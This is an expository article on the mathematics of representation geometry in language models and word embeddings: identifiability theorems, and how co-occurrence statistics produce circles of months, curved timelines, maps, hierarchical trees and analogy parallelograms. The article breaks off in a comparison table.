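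But researchers have only finitely many points, and they infer topology from the distances between them. In the first model, spring is 1.41 from both summer and winter, and 2 from autumn. In the second, it is 0.71 from winter, 1.41 from autumn and 1.58 from summer, so autumn is now closer to spring than summer is. A common way to look for loops is to join all pairs of points closer than some threshold, fill in every resulting triangle, and repeat with a larger threshold. In the first model, a loop of four seasons appears at 1.41 and lasts until 2. In the second, no loop appears at any threshold, because spring and autumn are already joined by the time all four sides are present, and that link divides the shape into two filled triangles. With many more points along the curve, the loop would appear in both models at a small enough threshold, but twelve months or seven weekdays may be too few.

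A linear probe's accuracy carries over to the other model, because one can use A to convert the probe's weights into those of an equally accurate probe. If a linear probe can read a city's latitude from the last layer of one model, another can do so in any model with the same predictions and the same width. Principal components don't necessarily carry over, because A can shrink the plane that contains a loop until other variation is much larger. A can also change cosine similarities, on which Modell and colleagues based their result about lengths along a curve.

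### The layers before the last

The theorem covers only the vectors that the network turns directly into scores. Suppose one early layer swapped the vectors for March and September, and the next layer swapped them back. The output would be the same, so we could not detect the swap from it. A flexible enough network could scramble and unscramble its vectors in countless other ways. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* presents a first general identifiability result for the vectors at arbitrary layers, which had been an open problem. The result covers next-token predictors, among other models.

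After a model reads "January", its final hidden state is used to predict what comes next, which is usually not the name of a month. The theorem therefore guarantees a loop of months in the last layer only if the distributions of what follows each month themselves form a loop. The theorem doesn't cover a loop that exists only in an earlier layer.

### When predictions are nearly the same

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem is useful only if models with nearly the same predictions also have nearly the same representations, up to a linear map. Roeder and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They trained two copies of a small word-prediction model, with two-dimensional vectors, on a standard collection of news text. The two models' vectors looked different, but a single linear map, fitted after training, brought them close together. In their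 experiments, the match improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the loss does not force models with nearly the same predictions to have similar representations. However small the tolerance, there are two models whose KL divergence is below it but whose hidden states are not related by any linear map.

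In the two-dimensional construction, the first model's unembeddings lie on a circle of radius ρ. Each context's hidden state points more nearly towards its favoured token than towards any other, so contexts that favour the same token form a cluster around it. The second model has the tokens in a different order around the circle, with each cluster rotated to its token's new position. Each hidden state keeps its length and its angle to the favoured token, so that token's score stays the same. The other tokens' scores change because each cluster has new neighbours.

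As ρ increases, the gap between the favoured token's score and any other grows in proportion to ρ. The probabilities of the other tokens therefore shrink exponentially, and both models assign nearly all the probability to the same token. They still assign different probabilities to the unlikely tokens, and the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities may even grow. But it grows at most in proportion to ρ, and the KL divergence multiplies it by a probability that shrinks exponentially, so the divergence goes to zero even though the hidden states stay the same.

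Nielsen and colleagues measured this on constructed models, using the mean canonical correlation as their measure of similarity. It is 1 when a linear map turns one set of vectors into the other and close to 0 when the two sets have almost no linear relationship.

| Length of the unembeddings (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
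| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The proof also covers topology. It includes contexts whose hidden states approach the border between two clusters from either side. The shuffle rotates one of these clusters and leaves the other in place, so hidden states that were arbitrarily close end up far apart. No continuous function, linear or not, can map the original hidden states to the shuffled ones. Without labels, the points might look like a ring in both models, but different tokens would be next to each other. The usual finding for months and weekdays is about their cyclic order, so it would no longer hold after the shuffle.

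As a corollary, both models in the construction can bring their training loss arbitrarily close to zero if each input in the data has only one correct answer. Most long contexts in a finite corpus meet this condition because they occur only once. Two networks that memorised the corpus could therefore both predict it almost perfectly and still have unrelated vectors.

The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that training produces them. The construction also requires next-token predictions to be nearly certain. If March and April were both plausible in many contexts, a model would have to give both tokens high scores there, and placing them on opposite sides of the clock would raise the loss. The KL divergence controls the arrangement of tokens that compete with one another, but hardly constrains tokens that never do. In language, a few tokens are usually plausible and tens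 of thousands are not, so the corpus may leave the arrangement of many tokens loosely constrained.

Their experiment with trained networks fits this reading. Nielsen and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier whose final representations were two-dimensional vectors, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In all ten copies, automobiles were next to trucks and cats were next to dogs. Aeroplanes were next to birds in only five copies, and frogs lay between them in four of the others. The researchers suggest that separating classes with very similar images would hurt performance, while the other classes have several equally good positions.

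Two of the copies had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. In one, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. This shows that models with similar losses can have different vectors. It is weaker evidence that models with similar predictions can, because the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, nearly as large as the loss. Also, with ten classes in two dimensions, each class can have only two neighbours, whereas in a space with thousands of dimensions a token can be close to many others at once.

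### Distances that do control the vectors

The trouble comes from how the KL divergence treats unlikely tokens, so Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that gives them full weight. It compares logarithms of probabilities. For each token y, it takes the model's log-probability in every context, divides by a typical spread ψ, subtracts the same quantity for the other model, and measures how much the difference varies from context to context:

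sd_x [ log p(y | x)/ψ − log p′(y | x)/ψ′ ]

where sd_x is the standard deviation over contexts and ψ is the standard deviation of the log-odds between y and a fixed reference token. If the difference were constant for enough tokens, the hidden states would agree up to an invertible linear map and a shift. The full distance takes the largest such value over tokens, along with matching terms that swap the roles of tokens and contexts and some small extra terms. In the clock-face models it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost ten-thousandfold.

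If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε. This guarantee is very weak for large models because it is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two-dimensional vectors and about 0.0001 for 4,096-dimensional vectors. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to apply.

Trained networks can be more alike than the theory requires. Nielsen and colleagues trained small three-layer networks to sort points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes by their angle, with 20 random starts for each setting. They kept only the networks that were more than 90% accurate. For every number of classes, widening the layers from 16 units to 256 reduced the average distance between networks and the spread of those distances, and made the vectors more similar. The task hadn't changed, so the extra similarity must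 have come from inductive bias, meaning the networks themselves or the way they learn. This is a toy problem, however, and the final vectors had only two entries.

A follow-up paper uses a simpler distance. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, take the difference between two models' scores for every token (after shifting each model's scores to average zero), square the differences, add them up and average over contexts. When the resulting distance D is small, the two sets of vectors must be close to linearly related. They also worked out what a small KL divergence implies about D. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, then

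D² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00001, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is about 53 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 would then limit D² only to roughly 530,000, which is too large to be useful in practice. The bound's dependence on τ cannot be improved except by logarithmic factors.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the practical consequences with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. One test used synthetic pictures of 33 bird classes, each annotated with one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. They trained the teacher so that linear probes could recover both the class and the attribute from its last layer. They then trained some students to match the teacher's probabilities, by minimising the KL divergence, and others to match its scores.

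| Network | Accuracy on class | Accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student matching probabilities | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student matching scores (absolute differences) | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student matching scores (squared differences) | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Random guessing would get the attribute right 3% of the time, so the student that matched probabilities had lost nearly all the linearly readable information about attributes, even though it recognised classes slightly better than its teacher. On a simpler synthetic task, a student that matched probabilities also placed different classes next to each other than the teacher did, whereas one that matched scores kept the same neighbouring classes as the teacher.

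These results overstate the gap somewhat. In both tests, the students trained on scores ended up with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so the two groups' predictions weren't equally close to the teacher's. Image classifiers with a few dozen classes are also quite different from language models, and Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet run the test on those.

Other researchers have found strong linear similarity among networks trained on the standard cross-entropy loss. Since a low loss doesn't guarantee this similarity, Nielsen and colleagues suspect that something else contributes, such as the dynamics of early training. They also mention work by Huh and colleagues, who compared many models and found limited agreement on linear measures but more on which items are nearest neighbours. The identifiability theorem would suggest the opposite, because it allows representations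 to differ by an invertible linear map, which preserves linear structure but can change the neighbours. Exact agreement in predictions is therefore unlikely to be the main reason real models have similar representations.

### Different prompts have different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, any two different prompts have different final hidden states at their last token in a transformer. This holds even when the model predicts the same next token for both prompts.

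The proof treats the distance between the two hidden states as a function of the network's parameters. If all the components are smooth enough (real-analytic), this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single choice of parameters that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making the last position attend to the first place where the prompts differ. Random starting parameters therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability 1. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but apart from a negligible set it does not flatten any region with volume, so the parameters also fall outside the zero-volume set after training.

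The assumptions are a finite vocabulary, a limited prompt length, smooth activation functions such as GELU, random starting values from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The result can fail if numbers are rounded to low precision or two tokens have identical embeddings. In billions of comparisons on six language models, including members of the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two different prompts with the same hidden state. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text of a prompt from one layer's hidden states at every position in the prompt.

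If the diversity condition also holds, different prompts must have different next-token distributions, though perhaps only slightly different, because their final hidden states differ. If a language had two contexts with exactly the same distribution of continuations, a transformer of this kind would almost surely never match both perfectly. Training could then approach, but never reach, the exact agreement that the identifiability theorem assumes.

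The result also holds for a network with random parameters, so it cannot come from the training corpus. It also doesn't determine how the vectors are arranged: the vectors for two prompts could be a millionth of a unit apart or on opposite sides of the space. But it does mean that some function can, in principle, recover any property of a prompt from the final hidden state. A trained model differs from a random one in how simple that function is.

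### What the vectors might stand for

The identifiability theorem says that two models with the same predictions agree with each other, without saying what their vectors represent. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give an answer for texts that arise in a particular way. They assume that discrete latent variables, or concepts, such as the topic or the sentiment, produce both the context and the next token, and that the context affects the next token only through these concepts. The probability of token y after context x is then

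P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | c) · P(c | x)

where c runs over all combinations of concepts. The last factor is the posterior, the probability of a combination given the text so far.

Setting this equal to the softmax formula, Liu and colleagues show that the final hidden state is approximately

h(x) ≈ A·[log P(c | x)] + b

where the brackets hold one entry for each combination of concepts, and A and b are the same for every context. Suppose the only concept is the topic, and an article so far has a 70% chance of being about sport, 20% politics and 10% technology. Its hidden state would then be a linear function of the three numbers log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1. This would explain why linear probes can often read concepts from a model, and Liu and colleagues report consistent results on simulated data and on models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families.

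The result needs several assumptions. The model's predictions must equal the true distribution, and the diversity condition must hold. The context and the next token together must nearly determine which concepts are present, leaving only a small total probability ε for all other combinations. The proof also needs a set of reference tokens, one more than the width of the model, that hardly differ in what they reveal about the concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the posteriors after two such tokens must be small compared with 1/|log ε|, which is about 0.07 when ε is one in a million. Function words such as "of" and "the" might meet this condition, but "goal" and "senate" surely wouldn't, and a model with thousands of dimensions needs thousands of tokens that do. Finally, once the context is known, swapping one reference token for another must barely change the log-posteriors.

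The matrix A is also usually not invertible. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, far more than the number of entries in a hidden state, so A must map many different sets of posteriors to the same hidden state and could flatten a loop into a line. In Liu and colleagues' formula, A is the product of two matrices. One comes from the model's unembeddings and is invertible, so all the merging comes from the other, which contains only the differences between tokens in the information they give about the concepts. Those differences are a property of the language. If their assumptions hold, the text alone determines which differences between contexts disappear from the last layer, and the model affects only how the remaining ones are stretched.

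## How can word co-occurrence produce circles, curves and trees?

The identifiability theorems compare models with one another, so they cannot explain why the months lie in a circle rather than in twelve scattered places. An explanation has to start from the text. The oldest such idea is the distributional hypothesis, which the American linguist Zellig Harris put forward in the 1950s. It holds that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote that we know a word by the company it keeps. Neither was thinking about shapes, and to explain those we need to know exactly what a model does with its co-occurrence counts. For static embeddings, researchers now have a good approximate answer.

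### From counts to vectors

The most common version of word2vec learns by telling real pairs of words, which appear near each other in the corpus, from fake pairs, which are drawn at random according to word frequency. There are k fake pairs for every real one. Each word has two vectors, w for the word itself and c for the word as a neighbour of others. For each pair, the program takes w from one word and c from the other, and converts w·c into a probability that the pair is real, 1/(1 + e^{−w·c}).

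Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which scores are best. Real copies of the pair (i, j) turn up in proportion to P_ij and fake copies in proportion to k·P_i·P_j, so the correct odds that a copy is real are P_ij/(k·P_i·P_j). The model's odds are e^{w·c}. Setting the two equal gives

w_i·c_j = log [P_ij/(P_i·P_j)] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. If "ski" and "December" appear together three times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. The PMIs of all pairs form a huge table, or matrix. Word2vec factorises this matrix (shifted by log k), approximating it as the product of two much thinner ones, the word vectors and the neighbour vectors.

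The derivation assumes the vectors are long enough for every pair to have its best score. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 1, the training objective was 31% away from its best possible value with 100-entry vectors and 7% away with 1,000-entry vectors. When vectors are too short, some scores must be wrong, and training puts more weight on getting frequent pairs right.

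PMI has an awkward feature, which is that it equals minus infinity for any two words that never appear together. Karkada and colleagues therefore use a close relative with a limited range:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)]

| How often the pair occurs, relative to chance | M* | PMI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | −2 | −∞ |
| As often as chance predicts | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.67 | 0.69 |
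| Three times as often | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Ten times as often | 1.64 | 2.30 |

Their theory rests on an earlier result that word2vec approximately finds the vectors whose products come closest to M*, in the sense of least squares. Those vectors come from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector φ is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix: for every word i, Σ_j M*_ij·φ(j) = λ·φ(i). The number λ is its eigenvalue. Scale each eigenvector so that its squared entries add up to one, and arrange the eigenvectors in order of the size of λ. The entry of word i's embedding on component μ is then

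φ_μ(i) · √|λ_μ|

An embedding with 300 entries uses the 300 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If no eigenvalue is negative and the embedding keeps all the components, the dot product of two words' vectors is exactly their entry in M*. With fewer components, the dot products approximate M* as closely as possible for vectors with that many entries. Words that often appear together therefore have vectors pointing in similar directions.

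Real text doesn't fit this simple picture, since about half the eigenvalues of M* for Wikipedia are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that their results still hold under a suitably adjusted symmetry assumption, but the negative eigenvalues are why their formulas usually predict the relative sizes of the components correctly but not the absolute sizes.

The counts do not fully determine the vectors. Multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix and the neighbour vectors by a matching inverse leaves every product between them unchanged. The identifiability theorem leaves the same freedom in the last layer of a language model. The square-root formula holds when the neighbour vectors start as a rotated copy of the word vectors, because gradient descent then keeps the two sets balanced. An unbalanced start could turn a circle into an ellipse. So even for about the simplest language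 model there is, the corpus fixes the shape only up to an invertible linear map (assuming the vectors have enough dimensions), and the geometry depends partly on the learner.

### The circle of months

Suppose that the entry of M* for two months depends only on the interval between them. December and January have the same entry as June and July, and the order of the two months makes no difference. Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Let each season have an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with its opposite:

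| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix like this is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves. For example, take the list (1, 0, −1, 0), which is high in winter and low in summer. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, by the spring row 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, by the summer row −0.8 and by the autumn row 0. The result is the original list times 0.8. The full set is:

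| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| One cycle a year, peaking in winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| One cycle a year, peaking in spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Two cycles a year | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Researchers subtract the seasons' average before computing principal components, which removes the constant pattern because it gives all four seasons the same coordinate. Scaled as above, the two yearly patterns put winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). These points lie in calendar order on a circle. The two eigenvalues are equal, so both axes have the same radius; unequal eigenvalues would give an ellipse. The last pattern adds a ripple, raising winter and summer by 0.22 and lowering spring and autumn by the same amount.

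The same thing happens with any number of equally spaced words. Multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix adds up shifted copies of the wave, and a shifted sine wave is a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so no other frequencies appear. If C(d) is the entry for two words that are d steps apart in a cycle of N words, the wave with n cycles has the eigenvalue

λ_n = Σ_d C(d) · cos(2πnd/N)

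where d runs from 0 to N − 1. The sine and the cosine share this eigenvalue, so circles come with the symmetry.

For the yearly circle to be the most prominent pattern, co-occurrence has to fall off with distance as well as being symmetric. Suppose writers liked to contrast opposite seasons, so that winter had an entry of 0.5 with summer and 0.2 with spring and autumn. The matrix would still be circulant, but the eigenvalues would be 1.9 for the constant pattern, 0.5 for each of the yearly patterns and 1.1 for the pattern with two cycles. The largest difference among the seasons would then separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

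In Wikipedia it does. Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.7 billion tokens, giving more weight to words that are closer together, and found that the entries for pairs of different months fall roughly exponentially with the interval. For a finely divided year, such a decay gives the wave with n cycles the amplitude

a_n = √[2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)]

up to a factor common to all the waves. Here σ is the interval over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7, measured in half-years. If σ is 0.5, or three months, the waves with two and three cycles have 56% and 39% of the amplitude of the yearly one. The loop is therefore far from flat. In three dimensions, the embeddings of the months form a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues compare to a Pringle.

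They checked the formula on static embeddings made from the same counts. The months formed the expected circle except for May, which was out of place because it is also a verb. They therefore left May out when computing the components. They also treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 dates traced the predicted waves, which is better evidence of a loop than twelve widely spaced points.

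Why should co-occurrence depend only on the interval? Karkada and colleagues propose a latent variable, the time of year that a passage is about. Suppose each word i has a favourite time t_i, and its frequency at time t is P_i·[1 + g(t − t_i)], where g is a bump that averages to zero over the year. "Ski" might peak in January and "beach" in July. If two words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

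P_ij = P_i·P_j·[1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K measures how much the two bumps overlap. The overlap depends only on the interval between them, so the symmetry follows from the assumption that all the bumps have the same form. Many words besides the months take part in this pattern, which is why the circle can survive even when researchers delete all the co-occurrences between months.

### Timelines and maps

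In the season matrix, the entry of 0.5 for autumn and winter closes the loop. A list of years has no such entry, because texts that mention 1700 are not especially likely to mention 2020. Here one can read the topology directly from the counts, because the shape is a loop if the first and last items are neighbours and a line with two ends otherwise.

Without the wrap-around, the matrix is no longer circulant, but for exponential decay Karkada and colleagues could still solve for its eigenvectors. These are again sines and cosines, but they do not complete a whole number of cycles. With the years scaled to run from x = −1 to x = 1, the sine waves sin(kx) must satisfy tan k = −σk, and the cosine waves, shifted to average zero, must satisfy tan k = k/[1 + σ(1 + σ)k²]. With σ = 0.5, the first wave completes about 0.73 of a cycle over the whole period and the second about 1.1. Plotting one against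 the other gives a horseshoe-shaped curve. Its ends bend towards each other, so the straight-line distance between two years does not reliably reflect the time between them, though the years are in the correct order along the curve. Adding further components produces the curve's ripples.

The Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow these curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the large number of articles about the wars, which makes the war years co-occur differently from other years the same distance apart. This supports Bishop and Cowley's point that the relevant statistics belong to a particular corpus and not to the language as a whole. Embeddings from a corpus with less military history would presumably have smaller kinks, but the years should stay in the same order.

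Places on a map vary in two directions, so the waves do too. The derivation for the months carries over to an evenly spaced grid that wraps round at the edges. Real places are irregularly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that co-occurrence decays exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the country and looked similar to the leading patterns in the Wikipedia embeddings. This test is looser than the one for months because the researchers chose the decay rate by eye and compared the patterns visually, although they report that the choice of rate made little difference. On artificial grids with edges, the theory reproduces the middle of the map accurately but distorts the borders, much as it bends the ends of a timeline.

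The waves also explain why a linear probe can read off a date or a latitude. Each component is a wave, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. On a scale from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π) · [sin(πx) − sin(2πx)/2 + sin(3πx)/3 − …]

so a probe that has access to the first few waves can recover x roughly, and each further wave sharpens the estimate. For a long cycle of evenly spaced words, the first wave leaves 39% of the squared error, three waves leave 17% and ten leave 6%. In general, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error, as a share of the coordinates' total variation, shrinks at least as fast as r^{−1/D}, where r is the number of components and D is the number of dimensions of the concept. Halving the bound takes about twice as many components for a timeline but four times as many for a map.

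The proof covers only concepts that wrap round, but the static embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, which don't, also followed the predicted rate. The test showed that the probe can overfit. In each trial, Karkada and colleagues trained it on 60 years and tested it on another 60. With about 60 components, it fitted its training years almost perfectly but did badly on the others until the researchers added a penalty on large weights.

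### Trees

Many concepts belong to a hierarchy rather than having a date or a place. Owls are a kind of bird, for example, and birds are a kind of animal. WordNet, a database of English words, records these "is a" links for nouns, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that the average entry of M* falls roughly exponentially with this distance. For instance, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism", relative to chance.

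Take the four words flower, tree, bird and fish. Let each have an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word on its own branch and 0.2 with the two on the other branch. This is the matrix for the seasons whose opposites attract, with the labels changed. Its eigenvectors can be written as follows:

| Pattern | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
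| Plants against animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The broad division comes before the finer ones, so a word's coordinates place it first on a main branch, then on a smaller one, and so on.

Nava and Wyart prove this for regular trees of any depth, including the more general words at the branching points. Swapping the two branches below any word leaves every distance unchanged. If a pattern is positive on one of these branches and equally negative on the other, its contributions to any word outside them cancel, because that word is equally far from the matching words on the two sides. The pattern therefore doesn't spread to the rest of the tree. This separates the matrix into independent blocks, one for each branching point and one for patterns that depend only on depth. The block for a small subtree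 is a corner of the block for a larger one, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as that of any such corner. Broad splits therefore have leading eigenvalues at least as large as those of fine ones.

For the seven-word tree of organism, plant, animal and the four words above, Nava and Wyart fit a decay of 1.967·e^{−1.235d} at distance d. The largest eigenvalue is about 3.5, and its eigenvector has the same sign everywhere and varies only with depth. The split between plants and animals has eigenvalue 2.7, and the two finer splits have 1.8 each. Because the finer splits have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, so a component computed from real data may separate flowers from trees and birds from fish at once.

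WordNet is much less regular than these trees, and individual pairs of words scatter widely around the average. Nava and Wyart also excluded words with more than one meaning among the candidates. They then sampled trees of 15 words from the hierarchy, up to 5,000 for each word at the top, and compared the leading components of static embeddings with the predicted ones. The two agreed much better than when the researchers shuffled the words, and this held across many parts of WordNet. The agreement concerns which words lie on the same side of each split, so it is evidence of nested clusters but does not establish that a continuous branching curve runs through the words.

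### Parallelograms

The best-known pattern in static embeddings is the analogy, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The four words form a parallelogram. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives this pattern by giving each word a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and assuming that each attribute affects co-occurrence separately.

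In the simplest version, two words that share attribute r appear together more often by a factor of 1 + s_r, and two that differ on it less often by a factor of 1 − s_r. The factors for different attributes multiply. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so apart from a constant the PMI is

β_1·a_1·b_1 + β_2·a_2·b_2 + …

where a_r and b_r are +1 or −1 according to the two words' attributes, and β_r depends only on s_r. Each attribute then has an eigenvector of its own. If β is 0.5 for royalty and 0.3 for gender, the embeddings are as follows:

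| Word | Royalty | Gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| King | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Queen | 0.71 | −0.55 |
| Man | −0.71 | 0.55 |
| Woman | −0.71 | −0.55 |

King minus man plus woman is (0.71, −0.55), which is exactly the vector for queen. Gender divides royals and commoners in the same way, whereas in a tree, the split between birds and fish has no counterpart among plants.

The derivation also explains why analogies work better with the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio than with the ratio itself, which had puzzled researchers. Multiplying out the ratio leaves an extra term, s_1·s_2·a_1·a_2·b_1·b_2, which adds a third component equal to the product of the two attributes. King and woman are positive on that component while queen and man are negative, so king minus man plus woman equals three times king's value, while queen's value has the opposite sign. The logarithm removes this term. Korchinski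 and colleagues' model also reproduces how analogies already appear in the leading eigenvectors, then get stronger and level off as one adds more eigenvectors.

A vocabulary can have several of these structures at once. Karkada and colleagues combined a season with yes-or-no attributes in one model and found that the season and the attributes occupy perpendicular sets of components. The seasonal circle stays intact and is visible in its own components alone.

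### Next-token prediction

All these derivations concern models that learn only from pairs of words. A language model learns from pairs that each consist of a whole context and the token that follows it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, show that something similar happens with these pairs, at least in a simplified model.

They start with a table that has a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token follows that context anywhere in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. Because the table is not square, it has singular vectors rather than eigenvectors. These come in pairs. Each pair has one list of numbers for the tokens, another for the contexts, and a singular value that measures the pair's strength.

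In a simple example, sentences of the form "The organism that … is …" can end in dog, cat, rose or oak. The description "eats" allows dog or cat, "grows roots" allows rose or oak, and four more specific descriptions each allow only one of the words. The strongest pattern in the centred table separates the animals from the plants, with a singular value of 1.73. Two others, each with a singular value of 1, separate dog from cat and rose from oak. This is again the ordering of a tree, and it comes from which words can complete the same sentences, although no context mentions a hierarchy.

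The table contains only ones and zeros because softmax can never give a token a probability of exactly zero. To approach zero for a token that never follows a context, the model has to keep lowering its score relative to the others. Among the tokens that do follow, score differences can settle at fixed values that match their frequencies. The growing part of the scores eventually dominates the directions of the vectors, and it depends only on which tokens can follow which contexts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis build on an earlier proof that the token and context vectors approach the singular vectors of this growing part, scaled by the square roots of the singular values, just as in static embeddings. The centred table is a stand-in for the growing part that has been proved exact in symmetric cases and is supported by experiments in others.

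Contexts with the same set of possible next tokens therefore end up with vectors that point in the same direction, as Zhao's thesis, *The implicit geometry of language* (2025), states. This holds even if "dog" follows one context 90% of the time and the other 10%. The vectors cannot become equal, because the predictions differ, but the difference between them becomes negligible compared with their length.

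This makes the result harder to connect with the circle of months. The circle came from graded frequencies, with February appearing near March more often than near August. In a large enough corpus, most short contexts that can precede one month will precede all of them, so the ones and zeros would hardly distinguish the months. The gradation would have to come from longer and rarer contexts. In a small sample of Wikipedia text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that the months formed a cluster of similar words, not a ring.

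At the other extreme, if every context has only one next token and all tokens are equally common, every singular value is the same and no grouping stands out. Most long contexts in a corpus occur only once, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that training on a long passage also involves predicting tokens from the shorter contexts at its beginning, which have more varied continuations. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) studies when semantic structure can appear during training if each context has a single next token.

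The order of learning also depends on the singular values. If the model is trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy and starts from very small vectors, each pattern stays near zero for a time proportional to 1/σ, where σ is its singular value, and then grows quickly to full strength. In the example, the model would learn to tell animals from plants first and would take 1.73 times as long to tell dog from cat. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same order in a two-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy on a larger set of such sentences. It distinguished animals from plants within 20 passes through the data and learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

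The theory relies on a severe simplification called an unconstrained features model, which replaces the entire network with a separate, freely adjustable vector for each context. A real transformer computes its context vectors with shared parameters, so changing the vector for "the cat sat on" also changes the vectors for similar phrases. It can also process contexts absent from its training text, for which the simplified model has no vector. The simplified model has no layers, so its mathematics applies only to final hidden states and unembeddings, while most of the circles and maps that researchers report come from earlier layers.

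The proof also requires vectors with at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, but real models use far shorter ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect a model with shorter vectors to keep the patterns with the largest singular values, and a small experiment using squared error supported this. Finally, the theory describes the result of training forever with almost no penalty on large vectors. Developers stop long before that, when the fixed differences that encode frequencies may still matter a great deal.

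Wang also tested a less simplified setting, training small transformers with ordinary causal attention on an artificial language in which each token depends on the previous three and their order. The language contained groups of synonyms, but the training data consisted only of 500,000 examples of contexts and next tokens and did not identify the groups. After training, the distances between token embeddings correlated strongly with the Hellinger distances between the tokens' contextual distributions. Hellinger distance measures how far apart the square roots of two sets of probabilities are. The embedding distances in these models therefore reflected graded probabilities, which is the kind of information that circles and timelines require.

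## Do trained language models have the shapes that their text predicts?

The formulas for circles, timelines and trees describe static embeddings, so researchers have to measure whether a language model's vectors take the same shapes.

### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues compared their theory with static embeddings made from Wikipedia and with two models from Google. Gemma 2 2B is a language model with two billion parameters, and EmbeddingGemma is a smaller model that turns a whole text into a single vector. They used short prompts such as "In the year 1776" or "The month of the year is January" and recorded Gemma 2 2B's hidden state at the last token.

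The comparisons differ in how strict they are:

| Concept | Static embeddings | EmbeddingGemma | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
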